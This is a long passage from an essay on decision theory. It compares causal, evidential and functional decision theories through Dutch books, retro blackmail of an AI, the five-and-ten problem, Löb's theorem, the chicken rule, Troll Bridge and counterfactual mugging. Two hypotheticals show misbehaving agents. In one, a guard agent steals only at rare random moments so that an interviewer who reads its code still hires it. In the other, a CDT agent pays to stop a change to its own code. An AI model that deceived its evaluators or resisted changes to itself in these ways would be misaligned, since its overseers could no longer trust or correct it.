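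Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain by having the seller offer on Monday, after she makes her prediction, to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent forecasts its own later choice as it would any other event, so on Monday it expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. It therefore pays the $0.20, though it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility rest on the claim that anyone who does otherwise is vulnerable to one.

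EDT agents can also disagree with their earlier selves. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to bind itself to taking one box, but takes both once it sees what they contain. Oesterheld and Conitzer think CDT's inconsistency is worse, because an EDT agent changes its view after seeing something new, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a CDT agent's change. Abram Demski likewise finds that only CDT is vulnerable to this kind of Dutch book, but he isn't sure how much weight such arguments deserve.

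A CDT agent would be safe from the seller if it were completely unpredictable, but she can profit even if it is only slightly predictable. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects the agent to leave. The agent values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, so it buys one for $1. The box it buys contains money only 45% of the time, so the seller makes about 5 cents a sale on average.

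The buyer could protect itself by tossing a coin, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers a coin toss to picking the box that looks better. A seller who can see the toss could also empty both boxes whenever the buyer uses a coin. Ratification doesn't help in the original offer, because none of the three options is ratifiable. An agent sure of buying one box would expect the money to be in the other, and an agent sure of buying nothing would expect money in both.

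Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they also suggest a way to repair the theory. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one where box 1 is probably empty and one where box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. The buyer would then buy nothing but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So a causal theorist who accepts that the offer exposes a fault can keep the causal answer to Newcomb's problem.

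Yudkowsky and Soares find a related fault in CDT, using a problem about a man who meets Death in Damascus. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he knows that Death has correctly predicted where he will be. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it acts as though one of the cities offers at least a 50% chance of survival. It therefore declines to pay $1 for a truly random coin, which would give it a real 50% chance. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong.

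### What a CDT agent would rewrite

A CDT agent can predict some of its losses. If it learns that the researcher is about to steal its code, it will pay for a chance to commit itself to refusing blackmail. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would keep it when given the chance to rewrite itself. CDT isn't reflectively stable, and Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar problem. Whether letting the AI repair itself would work therefore depends on which theory a CDT agent would adopt instead.

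They answer this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent will play against its own copy, with the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). Events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies the agent.
3. Each of the two agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma.

If the agent rewrites itself before it is copied, the change affects both players because the copy inherits it. The agent expects a payoff of 1 if it keeps following CDT and 2 if it becomes a program that cooperates with its copy, so it makes the change.

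If the agent misses that chance, then after the copying it treats its copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, the agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it doesn't turn itself into a cooperator. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's target shifts over time even when its preferences stay the same, because it can causally influence less of the world as time passes. The agent can foresee these shifts and would like to prevent them.

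A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time *t* would choose a successor that always does what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals at *t*. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on 1 March. If Newcomb's predictor examines it on 2 March, the successor takes one box, because the rewrite came early enough to affect the forecast. If the predictor examined it in February, the successor takes both boxes. The successor does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after the rewrite, but no better than the original agent in those that began earlier.

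A causal theorist can defend this difference, since nothing the agent does in March can affect an examination in February. But the AI was supposed to correct its own faults, and its new theory keeps the old fault for any examination before an arbitrary date.

### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this weakness matters even if an AI rewrites itself early, with most of its problems still ahead, because anyone who holds its original code can put it into a problem that began before the rewrite. In their example, retro blackmail, the virus and the sums of money are the same as in counterfactual blackmail, but the researcher predicts what the AI will do by studying its original code. The AI knows this, and it has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher's prediction has to account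 for this possible rewrite.

The AI should use the chance to rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher, studying the original code, would see that it leads to this rewrite and would not release the virus.

A CDT agent doesn't make the change. The researcher's forecast depends on the agent's original code, which nothing the agent does now can alter. The agent therefore assigns the same probability, *q*, to the researcher releasing the virus whether or not it rewrites itself. In its view, the rewrite matters only if the virus is released, in which case it would increase the loss from $100 million to at least $150 million. The agent expects the rewrite to cost at least *q* × $50 million and bring no benefit. If it is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the change.

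An earlier chance to rewrite itself would not help the agent, because rewriting its current code never changes the original. The successor has the same flaw, since it relies on causal counterfactuals from a time when the original code already existed. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that lets the agent reason that the program the researcher studies is considering the same rewrite and will reach the same conclusion. The agent could then infer that if it makes the change, that program does too, and the blackmail never happens.

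The AI's programmers could still solve the problem before they first run the AI. The code they write causes both the AI's behaviour and the researcher's forecast, so even a programmer who follows CDT would write an AI that refuses the blackmail. Retro blackmail is therefore an argument against leaving the repair to the AI, but it gives the programmers no reason to abandon CDT in their own decisions.

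Retro blackmail also requires the researcher to make a difficult prediction, working out from the original code what the AI will do after it has learned from the world and perhaps rewritten itself several times. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that this is possible. That may be reasonable for a short program, but if a system's behaviour depends mostly on what it has learned since, the researcher would also need to know what it learned.

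The argument applies to an AI that judges every possible rewrite by its current theory. An AI could instead try to work out which decision theory people would want it to have if they had more time to think. Arbital's proposal to delegate the problem is closer to this. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this approach as a fallback in case decision theory proves too hard, but they doubt that people currently know enough to trust an AI to make even that one decision well. Designers who settled for CDT as a starting point would also need more research, because they would have to say exactly what counts as the AI's action and its observations.

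### Do these problems reward irrationality?

Causal theorists can accept every sum in these examples and still give Gibbard and Harper's reply, that such problems merely reward irrationality.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward irrationality. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It would look excellent in a world where a predictor rewarded agents who followed it and punished everyone else. But everybody already knows that the alphabetical rule gives terrible advice elsewhere, and EDT has its own failures. "The problem rewards irrationality" is a fair explanation of why a theory with known faults does well in a special case. Used against a new theory, it assumes that taking one box or refusing blackmail is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

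Like Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares propose comparing decision theories only on fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. They also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. As far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, and no rival theory does better in them.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. Intuitively, a fair contest would instead punish the CDT agent for acting as a copy of itself does. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

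Schwarz's deeper objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that whether the outcome "depends only on" the agent's behaviour is itself a question about counterfactuals, which each theory answers differently. A follower of EDT would count evidential dependence, and EDT often does best by that standard. A causal theorist would say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payout depends on the contents of a box that the agent doesn't control. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but considers that reading tailored to FDT.

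He also thinks the result depends on when the counting starts. Among agents already facing a blackmailer, those that pay do better than those that refuse, but if the count starts before the blackmailer chooses a victim, agents known to refuse do better. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill likewise complains that "amount of utility achieved", Yudkowsky and Soares's main test, is underspecified.

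Counting outcomes from the beginning seems right for someone designing an AI, because designers care about everything that will happen to the system. But they can still keep CDT and, as Schwarz suggests, change what the agent wants. A CDT agent will refuse to pay a blackmailer if it is proud enough to prefer that both of them be ruined than to give in, and it will cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma if it cares about the twin as much as itself.

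Building in pride is a real alternative to a new decision theory. The pride would be part of the original code, so it should work against retro blackmail too. But alignment researchers want an AI to have the goals its makers intend, and a taste for revenge could affect its choices in situations unrelated to blackmail.

### What does "performing well" mean?

Sjölander thinks such disputes persist partly because people claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Joyce, for instance, wrote that he was convinced CDT was right about Newcomb's problem, while Levinstein and Soares wrote that EDT was right about it and CDT wrong. Sjölander finds no formal argument behind either statement.

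Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, is more open about the standard for a correct answer. Altair supposes that a parasite makes people fond of cats and sometimes causes nasty symptoms. An EDT agent will let itself love cats only if the pleasure exceeds the harm of the symptoms multiplied by the difference in their probability between cat lovers and others. A CDT agent will let itself love cats regardless, which Altair calls the correct answer. A footnote explains that correctness means maximising expected utility, which is "judged in part by our intuition".

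Sjölander proposes a measure that doesn't rely on intuition, based on the policy-maker who sets a whole population's decision theory. If U(*d*) is the utility that a person would get if the population's theory were *d*, the policy-maker should choose the theory with the highest average,

E(U(*d*)).

The expected losses in the evidential blackmail table are of this kind. They are calculated before anyone knows whether there is a scandal, and they compare agents that pay with agents that refuse.

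Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and that a new theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. Both proofs require that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and that a theory affect utility only through the acts it leads to.

The new theory differs from CDT because Sjölander defines CDT in terms of averages. A CDT agent chooses the act that would have the best average effect across the population, while a follower of personal decision theory chooses the act that would be best for itself. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, and score each person 1 for the better result and 0 for the worse. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6, whereas if everyone follows personal decision theory, each person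 does what is better for them and the average is 1.

Much of that gain comes from the condition about correct beliefs, which requires followers of personal decision theory to know exactly what would happen to them after each act. Nobody who knows that could do better under another rule. Sjölander suspects that some authors already took CDT to be about the individual agent's utility, in which case the new theory makes their view explicit.

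The result also doesn't cover the cases people disagree about most. It requires that a theory affect utility only through acts, but in Newcomb's problem the agent's theory may also affect the forecast. Personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes there, as CDT does. Counterfactual blackmail violates the same condition, because the researcher decides whether to release the virus by predicting how the AI will respond. By Sjölander's measure, agents that refuse to pay in that problem would each end up $100 million ahead of agents that pay.

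The measure suits Soares and Fallenstein's question, because a programmer who chooses an AI's decision theory is in much the same position as the policy-maker. It won't persuade a causal theorist who wants to know which act is rational for an agent that already faces the virus. Sjölander doesn't expect everyone to accept it, but asks critics to offer an equally explicit measure.

### How often would an AI meet such predictors?

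This would matter little if agents never met anyone who could predict them. Many philosophers doubt that people ever will. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, who calls Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez examined the real situations others had proposed as examples, concluded that none qualified, and challenged supporters to describe one that did.

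Neal responds to the challenge by describing predictors that rely on statistical patterns, but expects that no one will set up such an experiment, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. Schwarz agrees that Newcomb's problem practically never arises, but he thinks that situations structured like blackmail or the twin prisoner's dilemma arguably come up often.

Programs are easier to predict than people. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that anyone who knows a deterministic program's source code can, in principle, predict it perfectly by running it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems often, both with one another and with their programmers, who regularly act on forecasts of what a system will do. An AI's owners can make it harder to predict by keeping its code secret or giving it a source of true randomness. The code has to stay secret, however, because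 a blackmailer can carry out retro blackmail with only an old copy of it.

Whether refusing to pay is the better policy depends on the predictor's accuracy and the stakes. Suppose that the researcher in counterfactual blackmail always attacks an AI that would pay, and mistakenly attacks an AI that would refuse with probability *e*. If the virus costs $150 million, refusing loses *e* × $150 million on average and paying loses $100 million, so refusing is better whenever *e* is below two thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. In that case, even an FDT agent pays if *e* is above 0.1%. A blackmailer who makes enough mistakes and threatens enough damage can therefore collect from followers of all three theories.

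The box seller needs much less skill, since any edge over chance is profitable. People often fail to hide their patterns even when they try. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that predicts its opponents' moves. By October 2020, it had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

They also observe that an agent that voluntarily loses money gives other people a reason to arrange the losses. Newcomb's predictor has to pay out up to about a million dollars each time, which helps explain why nobody runs the experiment, but the box seller profits from every predictable CDT agent she can find.

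## How can an agent weigh an action it can prove it will not take?

In the problems so far, someone else predicted the agent. A program that can read its own source code may also be able to predict itself, which causes trouble even when no blackmailer or copy is involved. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The choice should be trivial, but some respectable ways of working out what would happen if the agent took the $10 lead it to take the $5.

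### Dividing zero by zero

Suppose that a deterministic program is going to take the $5. A fully accurate description of the program and its surroundings then gives probability 0 to its taking the $10. EDT needs the probability of each outcome given each act. If *A* is the act of taking the $10 and *B* is the outcome of having $10, the formula gives

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*) = 0/0,

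which has no value.

The agent could avoid this problem by being uncertain about what it will do, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. The theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and it is a logical truth that a particular program gives a particular output on a particular input. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code therefore knows its action before it has chosen. Realistic agents don't deduce every consequence of what they know, but they may still deduce their own action.

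EDT could ignore any act with probability zero, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares define it. In their example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. If it is certain it will take the $1, it ignores the $100 option and takes the $1. CDT sets the act by intervention instead of conditioning on it, so it never divides by zero, but it still needs a causal graph in which the act is a single node.

### The five-and-ten problem

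Logic seems to offer a way round the division. Instead of calculating a conditional probability, the agent can look for a proof that an action leads to a payoff. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs. The universe program, U(), pays out whatever amount the agent picks. The agent program, A(), works like this:

1. Search for a long but limited time for proofs of sentences of the form "(A() = 5 → U() = *x*) and (A() = 10 → U() = *y*)", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
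2. On finding a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

(The programs can refer to their own and each other's code through quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own text.)

If the proof search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because taking the $10 pays $10, so it seems the agent should find no proof that the $5 is better. The explanation depends on two facts about logic.

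Part of the difficulty comes from the meaning of the arrow. "P → Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10" is false, so "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" are both true.

The other is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can state and prove facts about the system's own proofs. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". Löb's theorem states that if the system proves that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then it proves P:

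□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" (□P → P) only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This is surprising, because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove this for every sentence. If P is a contradiction, □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. A consistent system does not prove a contradiction, so it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

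In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. In P, *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
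5. So if P is provable, P is true. The reasoning has used only the code of the two programs, so the system can prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Strictly speaking, a limited search calls for a version of Löb's theorem about proofs of limited length. There is one, and the argument works with it.)

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that the $10 would bring it nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns down the $10. Everything it has proved is true. It can also prove, directly from the universe's code, that taking the $10 pays $10, but its rule makes it act on any proof in which the $5 does better. More thought won't correct the mistake, and neither will experience, since the agent never takes the $10 and sees what it gets. Agents that don't use formal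 proofs can make the same kind of mistake, which is more generally called a spurious counterfactual.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since their agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what both actions pay, trying short proofs first, and take the action that pays more according to the first proof it finds. It would take the $10 here, because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But if the universe determined the same payoffs through a much more complicated calculation, proofs of the true payoffs would be longer, while the spurious proof would barely grow because it can bypass the calculation. This agent would then take the $5 too.

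### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein consider proof search as a general definition of the best choice. Their procedure, proof-based UDT, takes an environment program E(), an agent program A(), a set of policies, and a list of outcomes ordered from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each policy in turn whether Peano arithmetic proves "A() = this policy → E() = this outcome". It returns the first policy that has such a proof, or moves on to the next-best outcome if none does.

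This procedure works without anyone having to specify where the agent is in the world. In retro blackmail, for example, the researcher predicts the agent from an old copy of its code, and the possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure can prove that refusing leads to 0, because the old copy would refuse too, and finding that proof connects the copy with the agent. It can't prove the same of paying, since the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It therefore returns "refuse", whereas a CDT agent would pay. No computer could run the procedure in full, because it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether an endless search would ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable in a definition.

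Very simple agents raise a greater concern. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", which is worth 1, when "Med" would be worth 2 and "High" 3. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves "A() = Med → E() = 3", because an implication with a false first part is true. If the proof-search procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best policy. This example makes an untaken action look better than it is, whereas the five-and-ten problem made one look worse. Any statement follows from a false supposition, so the result depends on which implication the search finds first.

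The procedure's advice to this program matters, even though the program can't take advice, because the procedure was supposed to identify the best policy available to any agent in any environment. Soares and Fallenstein have no definition of "agent" that would exclude this program. They wonder how complex something must be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one.

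### Playing chicken with the universe

The procedure is more reliable when it evaluates itself. Suppose it returned Med because of a proof that it doesn't return Med. Then Peano arithmetic would have proved something false, which Soares and Fallenstein rule out by assuming that arithmetic is consistent. So a proof of this kind can't lead the procedure to return Med.

Other agents can follow the same principle as an explicit rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If the agent's logic is sound, it never finds such a proof, so the rule never makes it take an action.

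The chicken rule blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose again that the agent has a proof of P, which implies that taking the $10 pays nothing. It can also prove that taking the $10 pays $10. Both can be true only if it doesn't take the $10, so it has a proof that it won't. The rule then makes it take the $10, which makes P false. A proof of P no longer makes P true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

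Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* studies simple agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. For these agents, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best result. Löb's theorem gives a sense of why. Suppose an agent never takes an action it has proved it won't take. Then a proof of "I won't take this action" makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, so the agent never takes the action, however much it is worth.

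*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that an agent can get into the same trouble through facts that merely accompany its choice. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Suppose someone uses scans of its brain to prove that it will picture a 5. If it then took the $10, it would also have to picture a 10, which is a contradiction, and from a contradiction any payoff follows. A reliable predictor's forecast could play the same role as the mental picture.

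This objection seems to fail against an agent that searches thoroughly. If the agent derives a contradiction from "the agent takes the $10", it has proved that it doesn't take the $10, and that proof would trigger the chicken rule. An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable, since it might act on the false payoff before completing that proof. The essay's complaint that the chicken rule is a hack is harder to answer. The rule steers the agent away from one contradiction, but it doesn't explain how to construct a counterfactual.

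### Blaming the hardware

A more practical repair is to remove the agent's certainty. A program may know its own code perfectly, but it can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. Every action then has a probability above zero, so the agent can calculate the probability of each outcome conditional on any action.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that adding uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. Even if a conditional probability exists, it may be the wrong one to use.

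Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent that can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making the agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would. If the agent learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Consider an EDT agent that almost always takes the $1. When it does take the $100, a cosmic ray is the reason, so it values taking the $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It therefore takes the $1. Its estimate is accurate, because it does lose $900 whenever it takes the $100.

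By the same arithmetic, an EDT agent that almost always takes the $100 would expect to lose $999 if it took the $1, so it would keep taking the $100. Either habit is self-reinforcing, so evidence about its own behaviour gives an agent that takes the $1 no reason to switch to the better habit of taking the $100. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent in the habit of taking the $1, assuming it had taken the $100, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

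Löb's theorem can even lead an agent into a habit of choosing the worse action. Suppose a robot would do better to turn right, and that it trusts its logic more than its hardware. If it had a proof that its program turns left, it would take a right turn as a sign of broken hardware. It would expect a breakdown to have terrible consequences, so it would turn left. A proof that it turns left would therefore make it turn left. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the robot turns left even though turning right would be better.

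A CDT agent takes the $100 because its choice has no effect on cosmic rays. An FDT agent also takes it, because it supposes that its decision procedure had a different output and ignores the mere correlation with cosmic rays. The cosmic-ray problem therefore counts against EDT in particular. It also shows that making an agent uncertain about its action is not enough, since the agent can end up comparing its normal behaviour with a malfunction.

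### Trying every action

Designers can also make the agent take each action occasionally. In epsilon-exploration, a standard technique in machine learning, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise does what looks best. If it plays similar games often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule under which the agent takes a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This rule closely resembles the chicken rule, but high confidence triggers it instead of a proof.

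Even an agent that explores may learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it. Suppose the job pays $100 a day and there is $500 to steal. The interviewer may hire a guard that steals only on rare, random occasions, either because nobody can predict those thefts or because a single lapse doesn't seem worth punishing. On a day when it steals, the guard gets $600, so its experience suggests that stealing pays six times as well as honesty. If it starts stealing routinely, the interviewer won't hire it, and it gets nothing.

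By exploring at random, the agent learns what happens when it steals unpredictably, but it needs to know what would happen if it were the kind of agent that steals. These outcomes differ because the interviewer responds to how the agent makes decisions, much as Newcomb's predictor does. Random exploration can therefore solve the basic five-and-ten problem and still mislead an agent that other people can predict.

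### Troll Bridge

In Demski's Troll Bridge problem, which grew out of results by Sam Eisenstat, the chicken rule itself causes a problem for the agent. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and by default it doesn't cross. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

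1. Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given its code, it must have proved that crossing pays something better than −10.
3. It then has proofs that crossing pays two different amounts. Since it does cross, its logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent finds a proof of Q and doesn't cross.

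An agent that relies on proof understandably stays off the bridge, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent and therefore can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, since the troll's rule guarantees that the bridge would hold if arithmetic is consistent. The agent reasons as though stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

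In the second version, the agent maximises expected utility, so it can take risks. It also follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent thinks this would happen with probability *p*, crossing should be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*, and it should cross whenever *p* is below one half.

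The agent still doesn't cross. Suppose it had a proof that crossing yields −10. It would then never cross to maximize expected utility, so if it did cross, the chicken rule would be the reason and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make that statement true, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. The agent isn't weighing a risk, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

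The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs from stopping an agent from taking the $10, but in Troll Bridge a similar proof can stop an agent that follows the rule from crossing the bridge. Random exploration doesn't solve this, because the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, and a similar proof then works. An agent that learns both from experience and from new proofs could cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. A simpler learning agent that does no logical reasoning would cross from the beginning and keep crossing, provided it started out optimistic about crossing.

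Some readers defend the agent's refusal to cross the bridge on the grounds that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, and only an inconsistent logic could prove that. This is a good way for an onlooker to reason about the agent, but it is circular when the agent uses it to choose. A chess player would make the same mistake if she saw that exposing her queen would force checkmate in four moves, but decided against it because only weak players expose their queens and a weak player would bungle the next three moves. She should first work out what the move leads to on the board, without assuming that making it would turn her into a weak player. An EDT agent that refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem makes a similar mistake, with the lesion in place of the inconsistent logic. The bridge agent and the EDT agent both add "I perform this act" to what they already believe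 and see what follows.

The troll can also seem unfair, because it responds to the agent's reasons as well as its actions. The problem therefore fails the fairness test that Yudkowsky and Soares propose for comparing decision theories, so an agent's failure to collect the 10 is weak evidence against its theory. The agent's false certainty about the explosion is stronger evidence, because a good account of counterfactuals should give the agent correct beliefs about what would happen, even in an unfair problem.

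### Does any real system have this trouble?

Demski and Garrabrant argue that we lack a definition of a correct counterfactual. Even when an agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, they can't state what makes "if I took the $10, I would get $10" the right thing to believe and "I would get nothing" the wrong one. They accept that people have no difficulty taking the $10, and that nobody is likely to build an AI that searches for proofs about its own output. They also don't expect future AI systems to be written in formal logic, or intelligent machines to fail because they infer their own actions.

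The right answer seems obvious to anyone who reads the problem. Demski and Garrabrant think this is because whoever describes a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, leaving a hole where the agent goes. A reader can put different agents into the hole and compare the results, but the agent can't observe how the universe depends on it in this way. It would still be unclear how agents in the real world reach their decisions, even if there were no correct counterfactuals and agents just made them up.

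People's counterfactuals can be absurd too. Someone who is sure to take the $10 might think, when asked about taking the $5, "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm because it makes the worse choice look bad. The formal agent's equally absurd belief is about the $10, so it makes the better choice look bad, and the agent has no way to discover its mistake.

This is a convincing argument that a definition is missing. Conditional probability and logical implication are both precise interpretations of "if", but both can go wrong even on a very easy choice. Pearl's interventions give the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but only after someone has drawn a graph that separates the agent's action from the rest of the world. Specifying that separation is most of what a definition would have to do.

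It is less clear that people who build AI systems need the definition. A chess program can consider every legal move without first proving which one it will make, because its programmers have specified how each move changes the position. Demski and Garrabrant, like Bensinger, worry that developers who rely on confused ideas about agency will be in a bad position, and they doubt that the confusion will clear up by itself as AI becomes more capable, but the five-and-ten problem can't establish that they are right. The practical case is stronger when other people's behaviour depends on how the agent reasons, because programmers then can't just supply a table of actions and results. This happens with the blackmailer who holds the agent's old code and the interviewer who reads the agent's code before hiring a guard.

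## Should an agent follow the plan it would have made before it knew?

The interviewer who reads a guard's code wants to know what the guard would do later, alone with the money. When other people respond to what an agent would do in situations that may never arise, it matters when the agent makes up its mind. It can wait until it has observed something, update its beliefs, and then pick the best act. Or it can pick a policy before it observes anything, and afterwards do whatever the policy prescribes. In symbols, an agent that updates on an observation *x* looks for the act *a* that maximises

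E(U | *x*, *a*).

An agent that selects a policy looks for the policy π that maximises

E(U | π),

and on observing *x* it performs the act π(*x*).

Choosing a policy in advance and updating on each observation usually lead to the same act. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an AI that watches balls being drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it has to state the probability that the next ball is red. The policy that scores best on average is to state the share of red balls among those left, so after seeing one red ball the AI gives 4/9. An AI that updated its beliefs after every draw would give the same answer. A policy can prescribe a different act for each observation, so an agent that chooses its policy first can still respond to what it sees. The two methods lead to different acts when the agent's payoff in one situation depends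 on what it would have done in another.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) separates them completely. With Nesov's original sums, a predictor known to be honest asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet the predictor again.

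| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A policy of paying earns $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. But CDT and EDT agents update on the coin landing tails, so they consider only the first column of the table and keep their $100. An agent that knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, and would then pay. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn the rules and the result at the same time.

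If the predictor is right with probability *q*, an agent that would pay expects $5,000*q* − $50, and one that would refuse expects $5,000(1 − *q*). Paying is the better policy whenever *q* is above 0.505, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance.

Many people feel that paying is plainly irrational, because the coin has already landed, the $10,000 is no longer available, and the agent would get nothing for its money. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends this sort of reasoning for the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees the agent $1,000 more. By the same reasoning, an agent that can see how the coin landed should keep its money.

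One of Nesov's readers answered by describing what happens if the coin lands heads. The predictor apologises and explains that it would have handed over $10,000 if the agent had been willing to pay on tails, and the agent wishes it had been. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the reader argued that the agent should want to be the kind that pays, which means paying when asked. Another reader objected that the two cases are no longer equally likely once the agent has been asked. As with blackmail, the disagreement is about when to start counting. Agents that refuse end up $100 richer than those that pay if we count only agents that get the request, but agents that would pay end up $4,950 ahead on average if we count all agents that enter the game.

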